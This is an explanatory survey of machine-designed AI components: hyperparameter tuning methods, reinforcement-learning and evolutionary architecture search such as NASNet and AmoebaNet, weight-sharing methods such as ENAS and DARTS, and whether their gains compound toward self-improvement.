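# Neural Architecture Search and Learned Optimizers: The Record of Machine-Designed AI

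## What it means for a machine to design part of an AI system

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated search for a good layout for a neural network. It belongs to automated machine learning, or AutoML, a family of methods in which a program makes choices that engineers otherwise make by trial and error. Related work builds learned optimizers, neural networks that adjust the weights of other networks during training. Researchers tried architecture search as early as the late 1980s, but the field stayed small until Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google showed in 2016 that one network could learn to propose designs for another. White, Safari and colleagues (2022) reported in *Neural Architecture Search* that over a thousand new papers had appeared in two years. This work provides a long record of AI systems improving parts of other AI systems, which is useful for judging larger claims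 about machines that speed up AI research.

### What people decide before training starts

A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights, from thousands in a small network to billions in a large language model. Training sets the weights, and people traditionally choose everything else. They choose the architecture, meaning the operations in the network, their number and size, and the connections between them. They choose the optimizer, which is the rule that changes the weights at each training step. They also choose the data and the hyperparameters, which are the remaining numbers and options, such as how large each step should be. These categories overlap, since some papers treat the number of layers as part of the architecture and others treat it as a hyperparameter. Architecture search and hyperparameter tuning normally take the dataset as given.

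Most optimizers descend from gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error on a batch of examples, called the loss, and computes the gradient $g$: for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little the other way,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is too small, training crawls; if it is too large, the loss blows up. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014 and which became a standard choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight with small but consistent gradients therefore moves about as far per step as a weight with large ones. Adam still needs a learning rate, and somebody still has to pick it.

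Papers in this field report their results using a few common datasets and measures. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet accuracy normally means the share of unseen photographs for which the network's first guess is right. For text, the usual measure is perplexity, which reflects the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next word or word fragment. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to uncertainty among 20 equally likely options. Bits per byte measures the same kind of uncertainty per byte of text, so it can be used to compare models that split text into different fragments. Lower is better for both. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications a computer performs. Some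 papers count the operations for running a network once and others count them for a whole training run, so readers need to check which figure is being reported.

### The search loop

Every system that automatically designs part of a network needs a search space, a proposal method and an evaluation. The search space is the set of designs the search can produce. The proposal method picks a design to try, the evaluation scores it, and the proposal method uses the score to pick the next one. White and colleagues call the last two components the search strategy and the performance estimation strategy. They also point out that this division doesn't apply to methods in which all candidates share one set of weights, because those methods propose and score candidates together.

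In the simplest case, the designs are lists of hyperparameters. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes the tuning service that Google built for its own staff. The user repeatedly gets a suggestion, runs the trial and reports the result. The trial need not involve a neural network. The Vizier team also used the service to tune a recipe for chocolate chip cookies, with settings that included flour, butter, cayenne and baking time. Contract chefs baked each recipe, Google's cafe-goers scored the cookies in a survey, and the team found the later batches delicious.

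For neural networks the evaluation is the expensive part, because it contains a second optimization. White and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

Here $a$ is a design from the search space $\mathcal{A}$. To score it, the system must first find the weights $w^*(a)$ that give the lowest loss on the training data, then measure the loss on separate validation data. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, explain why one cannot choose the weights and hyperparameters together by minimizing the training loss. Many networks carry a penalty that discourages large weights, and a hyperparameter sets its strength. An optimizer that could change this strength while minimizing the training loss would always set it as low as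 possible, whatever the data, which would defeat the penalty's purpose. A long search can also pick designs that suit the validation data by chance, so an unbiased final score needs a third set of examples that the search never used.

Franceschi and colleagues report that training ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch on CIFAR-10 takes more than two hours on one cloud machine with a graphics processor. At that rate, training a thousand candidates would take about twelve weeks. Most search systems therefore use a proxy evaluation, which replaces the full training run with a shorter run or a smaller model.

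People also design the search space, and a result can owe much to that design. A small space of hand-picked options is easy to search but unlikely to contain anything new, while a large space of basic building blocks might contain something new but takes much longer to search. Franceschi and colleagues retell an example from a 2015 study of product reviews by Dani Yogatama and co-workers, who tuned logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% for one convolutional neural network and 92.22% for a better one. It did this well partly because the search space included how the program turned text into features, a choice that other researchers had fixed in advance.

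### Three ways to choose the next trial

Random search draws settings from a fixed distribution and keeps the best. Take a learning rate somewhere between 0.00001 and 0.1, and let the program draw the exponent of ten uniformly between −5 and −1. Four draws might give −4.6, −3.2, −2.2 and −1.2, which are learning rates of roughly 0.000025, 0.00063, 0.0063 and 0.063. If the four training runs come back with errors of 31%, 12%, 9% and 64%, the search keeps 0.0063, and the next round starts with no memory of this one. That sounds feeble, but the arithmetic is kinder than one might expect. If a fraction $p$ of the space is good enough, the chance that $K$ draws hit it at least once is

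$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

Franceschi and colleagues work through a case with three settings that matter, each of them good in half of its range. The probability $p$ that a draw is good in all three is then 1/8, and 23 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one such draw. Adding seven settings that have no effect on the result doesn't change the number of draws needed, whereas a full grid over all ten settings, with only two values for each, has 1,024 points. The number of draws does grow with the number of settings that matter, and for six the same calculation gives 191.

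The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which James Bergstra and co-workers introduced in 2011, does use the earlier results. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, takes it apart step by step. After some random trials, the program sorts them by score and splits them into a small better group (the top 15% in the original version) and a worse group. It places a small bell curve on every trial and adds the curves up within each group, which yields two densities showing where good and bad settings cluster. It then draws candidates from the better group's density and runs the one with the highest ratio of better to worse. Suppose there are ten trials of a learning rate. Fifteen percent of ten, rounded up, is two, and the two best had exponents −3.2 and −2.8. The other eight sat at −4.8, −4.4, −4.0, −3.6, −2.2, −1.8, −1.5 and −1.1. With bell curves of width 0.5, and leaving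 out the weak background density that the full method adds to each group, three candidates score as follows:

| Candidate exponent | Density of better group | Density of worse group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 3.5 |
| −2.9 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 7.6 |
| −2.4 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 2.4 |

The program trains the next network with exponent −2.9, which gives a learning rate of about 0.0013, and then sorts all eleven trials again. The word "tree" in the name refers to settings that exist only under certain conditions, such as an option for the third layer of a network that may have only two. Watanabe notes that the method tends to search near settings that have already worked. Optuna and Hyperopt, two popular free tuning packages, include the method.

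CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, works on a cloud of points instead of a list of past trials. As Hansen sets out in *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), each round samples new points from a bell-shaped distribution with a centre, an overall step size and a covariance matrix, which describes how far the cloud stretches in each direction and how it tilts. The best points then pull the centre towards themselves and reshape the cloud. Take two settings on logarithmic scales, a centre of (−3, −4), a step size of 1 and a round cloud. Four samples land at offsets (0.9, 0.6), (0.3, 0.6), (−0.8, 0.2) and (−0.3, −1.1) from the centre, and the first two score best, in that order. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the centre moves by (0.7, 0.6) to (−2.3, −3.4). Hansen's rule of thumb for this case blends 55% of the old covariance matrix with 45% of one built from the two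 winning offsets:

$$0.55\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 0.45\begin{pmatrix}0.57 & 0.42\\ 0.42 & 0.36\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.81 & 0.19\\ 0.19 & 0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

This round gave an off-diagonal value of 0.19, so the next samples will tend to raise or lower both settings together. The full algorithm also adapts the step size and tracks the direction in which the search has moved over several rounds. It needs settings that are real numbers, so it works well for a learning rate but poorly for a choice between two kinds of layer.

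How much a sophisticated search method improves on random search depends on the problem. Some researchers had argued that random search with twice as many trials was about as good as the sophisticated methods. Golovin and colleagues on the Vizier team compared it with CMA-ES and several other methods on standard mathematical test functions. They found that the claim held only when there were more than about 16 settings to tune.

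### How far tuning became routine

Franceschi and colleagues date much of the interest in automated tuning to 2012, when Jasper Snoek and co-workers used Bayesian optimization to tune a small image network on CIFAR-10 and cut the test error by 3% compared with an expert's settings. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried setting, and the method weighs the two to choose the next trial. TPE is a variant of this method.

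In 2017 Golovin and colleagues called Vizier Google's "de facto parameter tuning engine". One research project on recurrent networks, an extreme case, had used it to run millions of trials, each of which trained a separate model. A rule that stopped unpromising runs early halved the computing time for tuning deep networks, with results about as good. The team also credits Vizier with notable improvements to the models behind many Google products but gives no figures. Song later reported in *Open Source Vizier* that the system had thousands of monthly users and had tuned millions of objectives, and that its customers included Search, Ads and YouTube.

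There are better figures for the tuning of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) how they first tried a grid search, one setting at a time. Testing a single value took 1,000 games, or 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so six settings with five values each would have needed 8.3 days. They switched to Bayesian optimization and played only 50 games per trial. This left an uncertainty of about seven percentage points on each win rate, which the statistical model can take into account. In two design rounds before the match, tuning the program's look-ahead search raised its win rate against its own untuned version from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%. The paper's headline figure, 66.5%, appears in the detailed results as the win rate for a formula that divides thinking time among the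 moves.

These are sizeable gains for a program that experts had already tuned by hand, although a win rate against a near-copy is a narrow measure. The settings themselves are perhaps more interesting. Many were far from the hand-picked ones, and they depended on one another so strongly that no one could have reached them by changing one at a time, or in some cases even two. The program judged positions both by playing the game out quickly to the end and by using a trained network, and the tuner kept shifting weight from the playouts to the network. The team eventually dropped the playouts. AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games, also got its hyperparameters from Bayesian optimization, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), the next program, AlphaZero, reused them.

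Large language models made this routine hard to follow. Even the methods that stop bad runs early need a few runs at full size, which Franceschi and colleagues considered infeasible for the language models of 2024. The alternative is to tune a small model and carry the settings over to the large one, using scaling rules meant to keep the best values the same as the network grows. They judged those rules promising but still mostly theoretical.

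### What researchers hoped for

In his 1987 diploma thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system that evolved computer programs and then applied the same method to itself to evolve better ways of evolving programs, with further levels stacked on top. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he sets a high bar for true recursive self-improvement. The learning algorithm must be written in a language general enough to express any program, it must be able to rewrite its own code, and a surrounding framework must let only useful changes survive. He says explicitly that this is much more than adjusting hyperparameters. Neither Vizier nor the AlphaGo tuner comes close to this standard, because neither rewrites its own search method.

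Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed a research programme to pursue this ambition. An AI-generating algorithm would learn everything needed to produce general AI, including the architectures, the learning algorithms and the environments to learn in. His main argument is historical. Vision researchers first programmed their systems by hand, then hand-coded the features and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 let neural networks learn the features too. He expected the design of machine-learning systems to move from hand-coding to learning in the same way, and could point to an architecture search that held the ImageNet record at the time. He also argued that evolution, a simple process that produced human minds, proves that such an algorithm can exist. This doesn't show that one could run with a practical amount of computation, and Clune grants that evolution used an unfathomable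 amount. He thought, with high uncertainty, that his approach was the more likely to produce general AI first.

Google's publicity in May 2017 presented automated design as a way to let more people build neural nets. In *Making AI work for everyone*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that neural nets could now design neural nets, and hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to do what then took a few PhDs. In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, Le and Zoph (2017) also wrote of helping non-experts, and claimed accuracy on a par with the best human designs. Their experiments had occupied 800 graphics processors for weeks. They laughed when MIT Technology Review asked whether they were putting themselves out of a job. Pichai expressed a stronger hope in the magazine's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About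 Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), saying the work "could accelerate the whole field".

### Gains that add up and gains that compound

Accelerating a field can mean either a one-off gain or gains that compound. A one-off gain makes a product better or a job cheaper, but leaves the next improvement as hard to find as before. When gains compound, each improvement makes further improvements faster to find, so the gains grow from round to round. Only compounding gains would produce the runaway progress that people have in mind when they talk about AI building AI.

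Chen and colleagues write that the improvements from all the AlphaGo tuning tasks "were compounded", meaning that each team passed its settings on to the next and the gains accumulated. In one respect, AlphaGo's gains did lead to further gains, because the researchers also tuned the fast players whose games served as training data for later versions, and stronger fast players produced better data. But the word "compounded" can mislead, because a stronger Go program did not make the tuner any better at tuning. People carried knowledge from one search to the next by learning which settings mattered most and concentrating on those the next time.

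Vizier is a harder case because its search does improve with experience. Golovin and colleagues ran 30 short studies in a row on test functions with ten settings. Each study had only six trials but could draw on all the earlier studies. By the end, the gap to the best possible value was 37% of the gap left by random search. But all the studies had the same fixed target, and the closer a search gets to a fixed target, the less it can still improve.

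Gains compound only if the system being improved helps find the next improvement, either by proposing better designs or by reducing the compute needed to test them. A network that classifies CIFAR-10 images slightly more accurately does neither. A learned optimizer might do one of these, since it can in principle help train its successor, and so might a language model that edits the code for training the next model.

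## Architecture search by a trained controller and by evolution

The search that revived the field in 2016 used one neural network to propose designs for others. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a network's layout can be written as a string of choices. They generated these strings with a recurrent network, which produces one item at a time and carries an internal state forward, so each choice can depend on the ones before it. They called this network the controller and the networks it described child networks. The controller was a small LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard recurrent design from 1997, with two layers of 35 units each.

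### Writing a network as a list of choices

The first experiments concerned convolutional networks, then the usual kind for images. Each layer of such a network slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. For every layer, the controller chose the filters' height and width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels) and their number (24, 36, 48 or 64). It also chose which earlier layers would feed into the new one, including through skip connections, which are links that jump over layers. These choices can produce a network that doesn't run, so Zoph and Le added repair rules. They fed the image to any layer with no input, sent unused outputs to the final classifier, and padded inputs of unequal size with zeros.

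A program then built the child network, trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and tested it on 5,000 others. The reward was the cube of the best accuracy in the last five epochs. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so going from 92% to 93% accuracy raises the reward from 0.779 to 0.804. The first child networks had six layers, and two more were added after every 1,600 networks.

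### How the reward changes the controller

Ordinary gradient descent cannot train the controller on this reward, because the accuracy of a finished network has no gradient with respect to the controller's weights. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning instead, in which a system tries actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Their rule, REINFORCE, comes from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. For a batch of $m$ child networks, each described by $T$ choices, it moves the controller's weights $\theta$ in the direction

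$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the controller gave to choice $a_t$ after the earlier choices, $R_k$ is the reward of the $k$-th child, and the baseline $b$ is a moving average of earlier results. The gradient of $\log P$ points towards weights that make the choice more likely. The update therefore makes a child's choices more likely if its reward beats the baseline and less likely if it falls short. Without the baseline, every choice would get some push upwards, because every reward is positive. The updates would still be right on average, but each one would be much noisier.

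Consider a single choice, the filter height, and suppose the controller begins with equal scores for 1, 3, 5 and 7, which gives each a probability of 25%. The batch has two children. One uses height 3 and reaches 92% accuracy, for a reward of 0.779. The other uses height 7 and reaches 86%, for a reward of 0.636. With a baseline of 0.700, the differences are +0.079 and −0.064. The gradient of the log probability, taken with respect to the four scores, is 0.75 for the height that the controller chose and −0.25 for each of the others. The update is then

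$$\tfrac12\big[0.079\,(-0.25,\,0.75,\,-0.25,\,-0.25)-0.064\,(-0.25,\,-0.25,\,-0.25,\,0.75)\big]\approx(-0.002,\;0.038,\;-0.002,\;-0.034).$$

Adding these numbers to the scores raises the probability of height 3 to 25.9% and lowers that of height 7 to 24.2%. In the real system, the controller computes the scores from its weights, so the update changes those weights and also affects other choices.

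All the choices in one network description share the same reward, so the controller becomes more likely to repeat a poor filter width if the rest of the network is good. Only averaging over many networks can separate useful choices from those that happened to appear in good networks, so the method has to train many of them. Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller with eight child networks each, training 800 networks at once on 800 graphics processors. The CIFAR-10 search went through 12,800 networks. They do not state how long it took, and later accounts conflict.

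### What the first search found

| Network | Layers | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no pooling | 15 | 4.2 | 5.50% |
| Search, controller also sets how far filters move | 20 | 2.5 | 6.01% |
| Search, pooling at two fixed places | 39 | 7.1 | 4.47% |
| Same network with 40 more filters per layer | 39 | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet (human design) | 100 | 27.2 | 3.74% |
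| DenseNet-BC (human design) | 190 | 25.6 | 3.46% |

The controller's own best network had an error of 4.47%, which people reduced to the headline figure of 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. People had also simplified the search beforehand. They fixed the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image by summarizing small patches, and grouped the layers in threes so that the controller needed to describe only 13 groups. The enlarged network narrowly beat one version of DenseNet, a human design in which each layer receives the output of many earlier layers, and ran 1.05 times as fast. A newer DenseNet had a lower error, 3.46%, but Zoph and Le considered that comparison inexact because the newer network used a parameter-saving technique that they had not. Their abstract's claim that the design "rivals" the best human one seems fair.

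The controller placed many skip connections in the 15-layer network, and these mattered to its accuracy. Removing them all raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%, while connecting every layer to every other layer raised it slightly, to 5.56%.

A second search designed a recurrent cell, the formula that a recurrent network applies at each word to combine that word with its running state. The controller filled in a tree of operations, choosing at each node whether to add or multiply and which of four functions to apply. It could test about 15,000 of the roughly $6\times10^{16}$ possible cells. On the Penn Treebank, a small and much-used collection of English text, the best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. The new model had 54 million weights, compared with 24 million for the earlier one, but a version with 25 million still scored 64.0. The controller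 also beat random search in the same space. Zoph and Le then put the cell into Google's translation system, which engineers had tuned for LSTMs, and gained half a point on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. When Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tuned the searched cell and an LSTM equally in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), the searched cell lost its advantage on the Penn Treebank, scoring 59.7 against the LSTM's 58.3.

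### NASNet: search small, then stack

CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank are small datasets. In *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues estimated that running the same search directly on ImageNet would have needed many months of training. Their solution, described in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), was to have the controller design only one module, or cell, since human designers often built networks by repeating one good module. The controller designed the cell on CIFAR-10, and the researchers then stacked copies of it into networks for ImageNet. They reused only the cell's layout and trained the networks' weights from scratch.

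People fixed the plan for stacking cells in advance. A "normal" cell keeps the image the same size, and a "reduction" cell halves its height and width. The network is a run of normal cells, then a reduction cell, then another run, and the number of filters doubles at each reduction. People also set the length of the runs, the starting number of filters, and the number of blocks in each cell, which was five. They added reduction cells for ImageNet because its images are larger. They chose the 13 permitted operations because these were common in the literature. The operations were convolutions of several shapes and sizes, several kinds of pooling, and an identity operation that passes its input through unchanged.

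For each block, the controller picked two inputs from the outputs of the two preceding cells or of earlier blocks in the same cell. It picked one operation for each input and chose whether to add the two results or place them side by side. A block might, for example, apply 3×3 average pooling to one input and a 5×5 convolution to the other, then add the results. With five choices per block, five blocks per cell and two kinds of cell, a complete design takes 50 choices. White and colleagues put the size of the space at $10^{35}$ architectures, all of which follow the same human-designed plan.

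The search used 500 graphics processors over four days to train 20,000 child networks for 20 epochs each. That comes to 2,000 processor-days, or 48,000 processor-hours; a footnote in the paper mislabels the 2,000 as hours. The team then fully trained the best 250 designs to choose the final one. They replaced REINFORCE with proximal policy optimization, a newer reinforcement learning rule, because it was faster and more stable.

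The 2017 controller was again an LSTM, now with one layer of 100 units, and it began from random weights. It did not use the recurrent cell that the first search had produced, although that cell had outscored the LSTM by its designers' figures. The team did carry over its experience from the first search, since Zoph and colleagues name the earlier cell among the inspirations for the new search space.

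The largest network built from the winning cell, NASNet-A, reached 82.7% on ImageNet, compared with 81.5% for the best published human design. An unpublished human design, SENet, had also reached 82.7%, but it used 42.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, while NASNet-A used 23.8 billion. Part of NASNet-A's 1.2-point lead over the best published design probably came from training rather than from the cell. The team had devised a technique that switches off random paths through the cell increasingly often as training goes on, and found that it improved the results significantly. In a later Google paper, the technique contributed 0.3 points to the accuracy of a similar network.

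The transfer is stronger evidence for the method than the margin is. A cell chosen from short training runs on tiny photographs also worked in far larger networks of several sizes on a dataset with 1,000 classes. A small version scored 74.0%, about three points above the best hand-made networks in the team's comparison that needed similar amounts of computation. Small networks built with cells from two other searches, over slightly different search spaces, scored lower, at 72.8% and 72.5%.

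### Evolution that discards the oldest

Zoph and colleagues had also tried random search in the NASNet space. The controller's best design beat random search by more than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the gap was smaller than in the 2016 work, which they took as a sign that the space was well built. The smaller gap also raised the question of how much the trained controller was contributing. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018), by another Google team, kept the NASNet space with a shorter list of operations and replaced the controller with evolution.

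Their algorithm begins with 100 random designs, trains each one and records its accuracy. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw 25 designs at random from the population and take the most accurate as the parent.
2. Copy the parent with one random change. The change either swaps an operation for another or reconnects an input to a different source. In 5% of cases the copy is exact.
3. Train the child from scratch and add it to the population.
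4. Remove the oldest design, however good it is.

The last step was new. The usual version of this method removes the worst design in the sample, so a good one can stay indefinitely. But training is noisy, and a mediocre design sometimes scores well by luck. The top design in a population of 100 has a 22% chance of appearing in any one sample, so under the usual rule a lucky one could parent more than 4,000 of the 20,000 networks in a search. With ageing, it is removed after 100 cycles and about 22 children. Its layout can survive only through descendants that also train well. Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture and tested it in an artificial search space where noise was the only difficulty. Ageing did better there and in most of their small experiments on real images.

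They then compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, using the same code to build, train and score networks on CIFAR-10 and stopping each search after 20,000 networks. They had first tried five settings for evolution and eight learning rates for reinforcement learning, in addition to the tuning the NASNet team had already done. They ran each method five times, and each run took about seven days on 450 graphics processors. The fifteen runs used roughly 47,000 processor-days in total, which helps explain why few other groups could check such results.

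Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, reaching half of its final gain in about half the time. By the end, the two methods had similar accuracy, and both were ahead of random search. When the team enlarged the best designs and trained them fully, the evolved networks needed fewer operations than those from reinforcement learning. Real and colleagues suspected that this was a side effect of running many machines at once, because fast networks finish training early and so can reproduce early. They acknowledged that more tuning might have improved reinforcement learning and that random search might catch up if it ran for very long. Evolution's clearest advantage was its simplicity, because it has no controller to train.

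The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8% on ImageNet, 0.1 points higher than NASNet-A, which was about the same size. The team then widened AmoebaNet-A until they ran out of memory. The largest version had 469 million weights and used about four and a half times as much computation per image. It reached 83.9%, a new record, so almost all of the improvement over NASNet-A came from size.

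### The cells in use

Huang, Cheng and colleagues at Google continued in that direction with *GPipe* (2018), which described software that splits a network too large for one chip across several. They used it to train a sister design, AmoebaNet-B, which had 557 million weights and reached 84.4%. AmoebaNets were awkward to split because their layers differ so much in size. With four times as many chips, another relative, AmoebaNet-D, trained about 2.9 times as fast, while a Transformer, the human-designed architecture behind today's language models, trained 3.5 times as fast. AmoebaNet-D also won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet. Real and colleagues report that people made it by extrapolating the evolutionary process by hand and then optimizing the result for speed. *torchgpipe* (2020) still used AmoebaNet-D to measure the performance of a new version of the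 splitting software.

On phones, the cells proved slow. The searches had rewarded accuracy alone, and the usual estimate of a network's cost, its count of multiply-adds, turned out to be a poor guide to its speed. *MnasNet* (2018) gives these timings on a Google Pixel phone:

| Network | Designed by | Multiply-adds (millions) | ImageNet accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | people | 575 | 70.6% | 113 ms |
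| MobileNetV2 (1.4×) | people | 585 | 74.7% | 143 ms |
| NASNet-A | search | 564 | 74.0% | 183 ms |
| AmoebaNet-A | search | 555 | 74.5% | 190 ms |

By 2018, a newer human design was faster and slightly more accurate than either searched cell at this size. In *ShuffleNet V2*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attributed part of the searched cells' slowness to their many small operations. A NASNet-A block contains 13, compared with two or three in the human-designed ResNet. Graphics processors work best on a few large operations, and every extra one adds overhead. When Ma and colleagues split one operation into four smaller ones with the same total arithmetic, the test network ran about three times slower on a graphics processor but only slightly slower on a phone chip. *ProxylessNAS* (2018) reports that NASNet-A took 38.3 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, while an equally accurate network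 took 6.1. The search that produced the faster network had included measured phone speed in its reward.

The complicated cells were sometimes worth the extra computation. *Towards Real-Time Action Recognition on Mobile Devices Using Deep Models* (2019) compared small networks for recognizing actions in video and found that the mobile version of NASNet-A was the most accurate, though it took twice as much phone processor time as MobileNetV2. The idea of searching for a cell lasted longer than any of these cells. White and colleagues describe cell-based search spaces as perhaps the most popular kind in the field. Reinforcement learning, which had started the revival, lost its prominence after evolution and Bayesian optimization beat it in direct comparisons.

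## Cheaper search through shared weights, and the random baselines

The NASNet search trained 20,000 networks, recorded a score for each and discarded the weights. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, identified this as the main waste in architecture search. Their system, ENAS, shared one set of weights among all the candidates and found a cell for CIFAR-10 in less than 12 hours on a single graphics processor. NASNet had taken about 48,000 processor-hours, although its search space was also far larger. Once a search took so little computation, other groups could repeat it and compare it with simple alternatives. They found that much of the reported accuracy came from the search space and the training procedure, and less from the search itself.

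### One network that holds every candidate

ENAS starts from a graph that contains every operation and connection the search allows, and each candidate is a part of this graph. The graph for the recurrent cell search has 12 nodes. For each node, the controller picks an earlier node as input and one of four functions. Every pair of nodes has its own weights, so two candidate cells that both feed node 2 into node 5 use the same weights for that link, and training one cell changes the other. The 66 pairs and four functions can form about $10^{15}$ different cells.

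Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller stays fixed and samples one candidate for each batch of training data, and gradient descent updates the weights that this candidate uses. In the second, the shared weights stay fixed and REINFORCE updates the controller, as in the original controller search. For images, the reward is the candidate's accuracy on one validation batch, so the program can score a candidate quickly, without a training run. At the end, the program samples several candidates, picks the one that scores best on a single validation batch, and trains it from scratch.

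The ENAS cell reached a test error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for NASNet-A. Both figures include Cutout, which blanks out a square in each image during training. To test whether the search or the search space deserved the credit, Pham and colleagues also trained one random design from each of their spaces. Without Cutout, the random image cells had an error of 6.77%, compared with 3.54% for the searched ones. On the Penn Treebank, the random recurrent cell had a perplexity of 81.2, compared with 55.8 for the searched one. A single random design is a weak baseline for a search that samples thousands of candidates, so these gaps are weaker evidence for the search than their size suggests.

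### Turning the choice into a mixture

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller altogether. The name stands for differentiable architecture search. In the DARTS search network, each connection, or edge, applies all the candidate operations at once and adds up their outputs in adjustable proportions. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of operations and $\alpha_o$ is a score for operation $o$, the edge computes

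$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x).$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to one. The output changes smoothly with the scores, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them. Gradient descent can then adjust the architecture the same way it adjusts the weights.

Suppose an edge has three operations: a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch) and a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged). All three scores start at zero, so each operation has a share of one third. For simplicity, assume each operation outputs a single number, 0.9 for the convolution, 0.3 for pooling and 0.6 for the skip connection. The edge outputs their weighted average, 0.6. Assume also that the validation loss falls by one unit for each unit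 increase in the edge's output. The effect of an operation's score on the edge's output is the operation's share times the difference between its output and the edge's. That gives 1/3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.1 for the convolution, −0.1 for pooling and 0 for the skip connection. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and the shares become 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%.

After many steps the scores might be 1.2, −0.6 and 0.9, which give shares of 52%, 9% and 39%. DARTS then keeps the convolution and discards the other two operations. With the same three outputs as before, the edge's output rises from 0.73 to 0.9. In a full image cell, DARTS also keeps only the two strongest incoming edges of each node. Because the rest of the search network had adapted to the mixture, a good mixture does not guarantee a good final network.

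DARTS still has to solve the usual nested problem of architecture search, with the scores $\alpha$ in place of a discrete design. The scores should minimize the loss on the validation data, given weights $w$ that minimize the loss on the training data. Solving this exactly would mean training the network to the end before every change to the scores. DARTS looks ahead by only one training step, of size $\xi$, and alternates two updates. It moves the scores against the gradient

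$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w-\xi\,\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\;\alpha\big),$$

and then moves the weights against the gradient of the training loss. Setting $\xi$ to zero makes the search faster but raised the CIFAR-10 error from 2.76% to 3.00%. The separation of the data matters more. When Liu and colleagues alternated the two updates on the training and validation data combined, the error rose to 4.16%.

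The DARTS cell with the 2.76% error rate took four processor-days to find, compared with 3,150 for AmoebaNet. On the Penn Treebank, DARTS reached a perplexity of 55.7. Liu and colleagues used a stronger random baseline than Pham's team had. The best of 24 random image cells had an error of 3.29%, and the best of eight random recurrent cells had a perplexity of 59.4. When they retrained the published ENAS recurrent cell in their own set-up, it had a perplexity of 58.6. ENAS had appeared to beat random choice by 25 points, but in this comparison it was only 0.8 points ahead.

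### Cells full of skip connections

In a well-known failure, DARTS fills the cell with skip connections. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), Zela, Elsken and colleagues produced this failure by running DARTS with its original settings on simplified search spaces. In one space, every edge offered only a 3×3 convolution or a skip connection. DARTS chose the skip connection almost everywhere, and the resulting networks averaged 4.42% error on CIFAR-10, although the same space contained networks with errors of about 3.3%. In another space, the alternative to the convolution was random noise, which DARTS chose for five of the eight operations in its normal cell.

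A very small search space showed how this happens. It offered the same three kinds of operation as the example above and contained only 81 networks, all of which the team trained beforehand to learn which was best. DARTS came close to the best network, but from about epoch 40 its choices got worse. The search network's validation error, which DARTS was designed to minimize, had settled at a low value and no longer reliably indicated how well the final network would perform.

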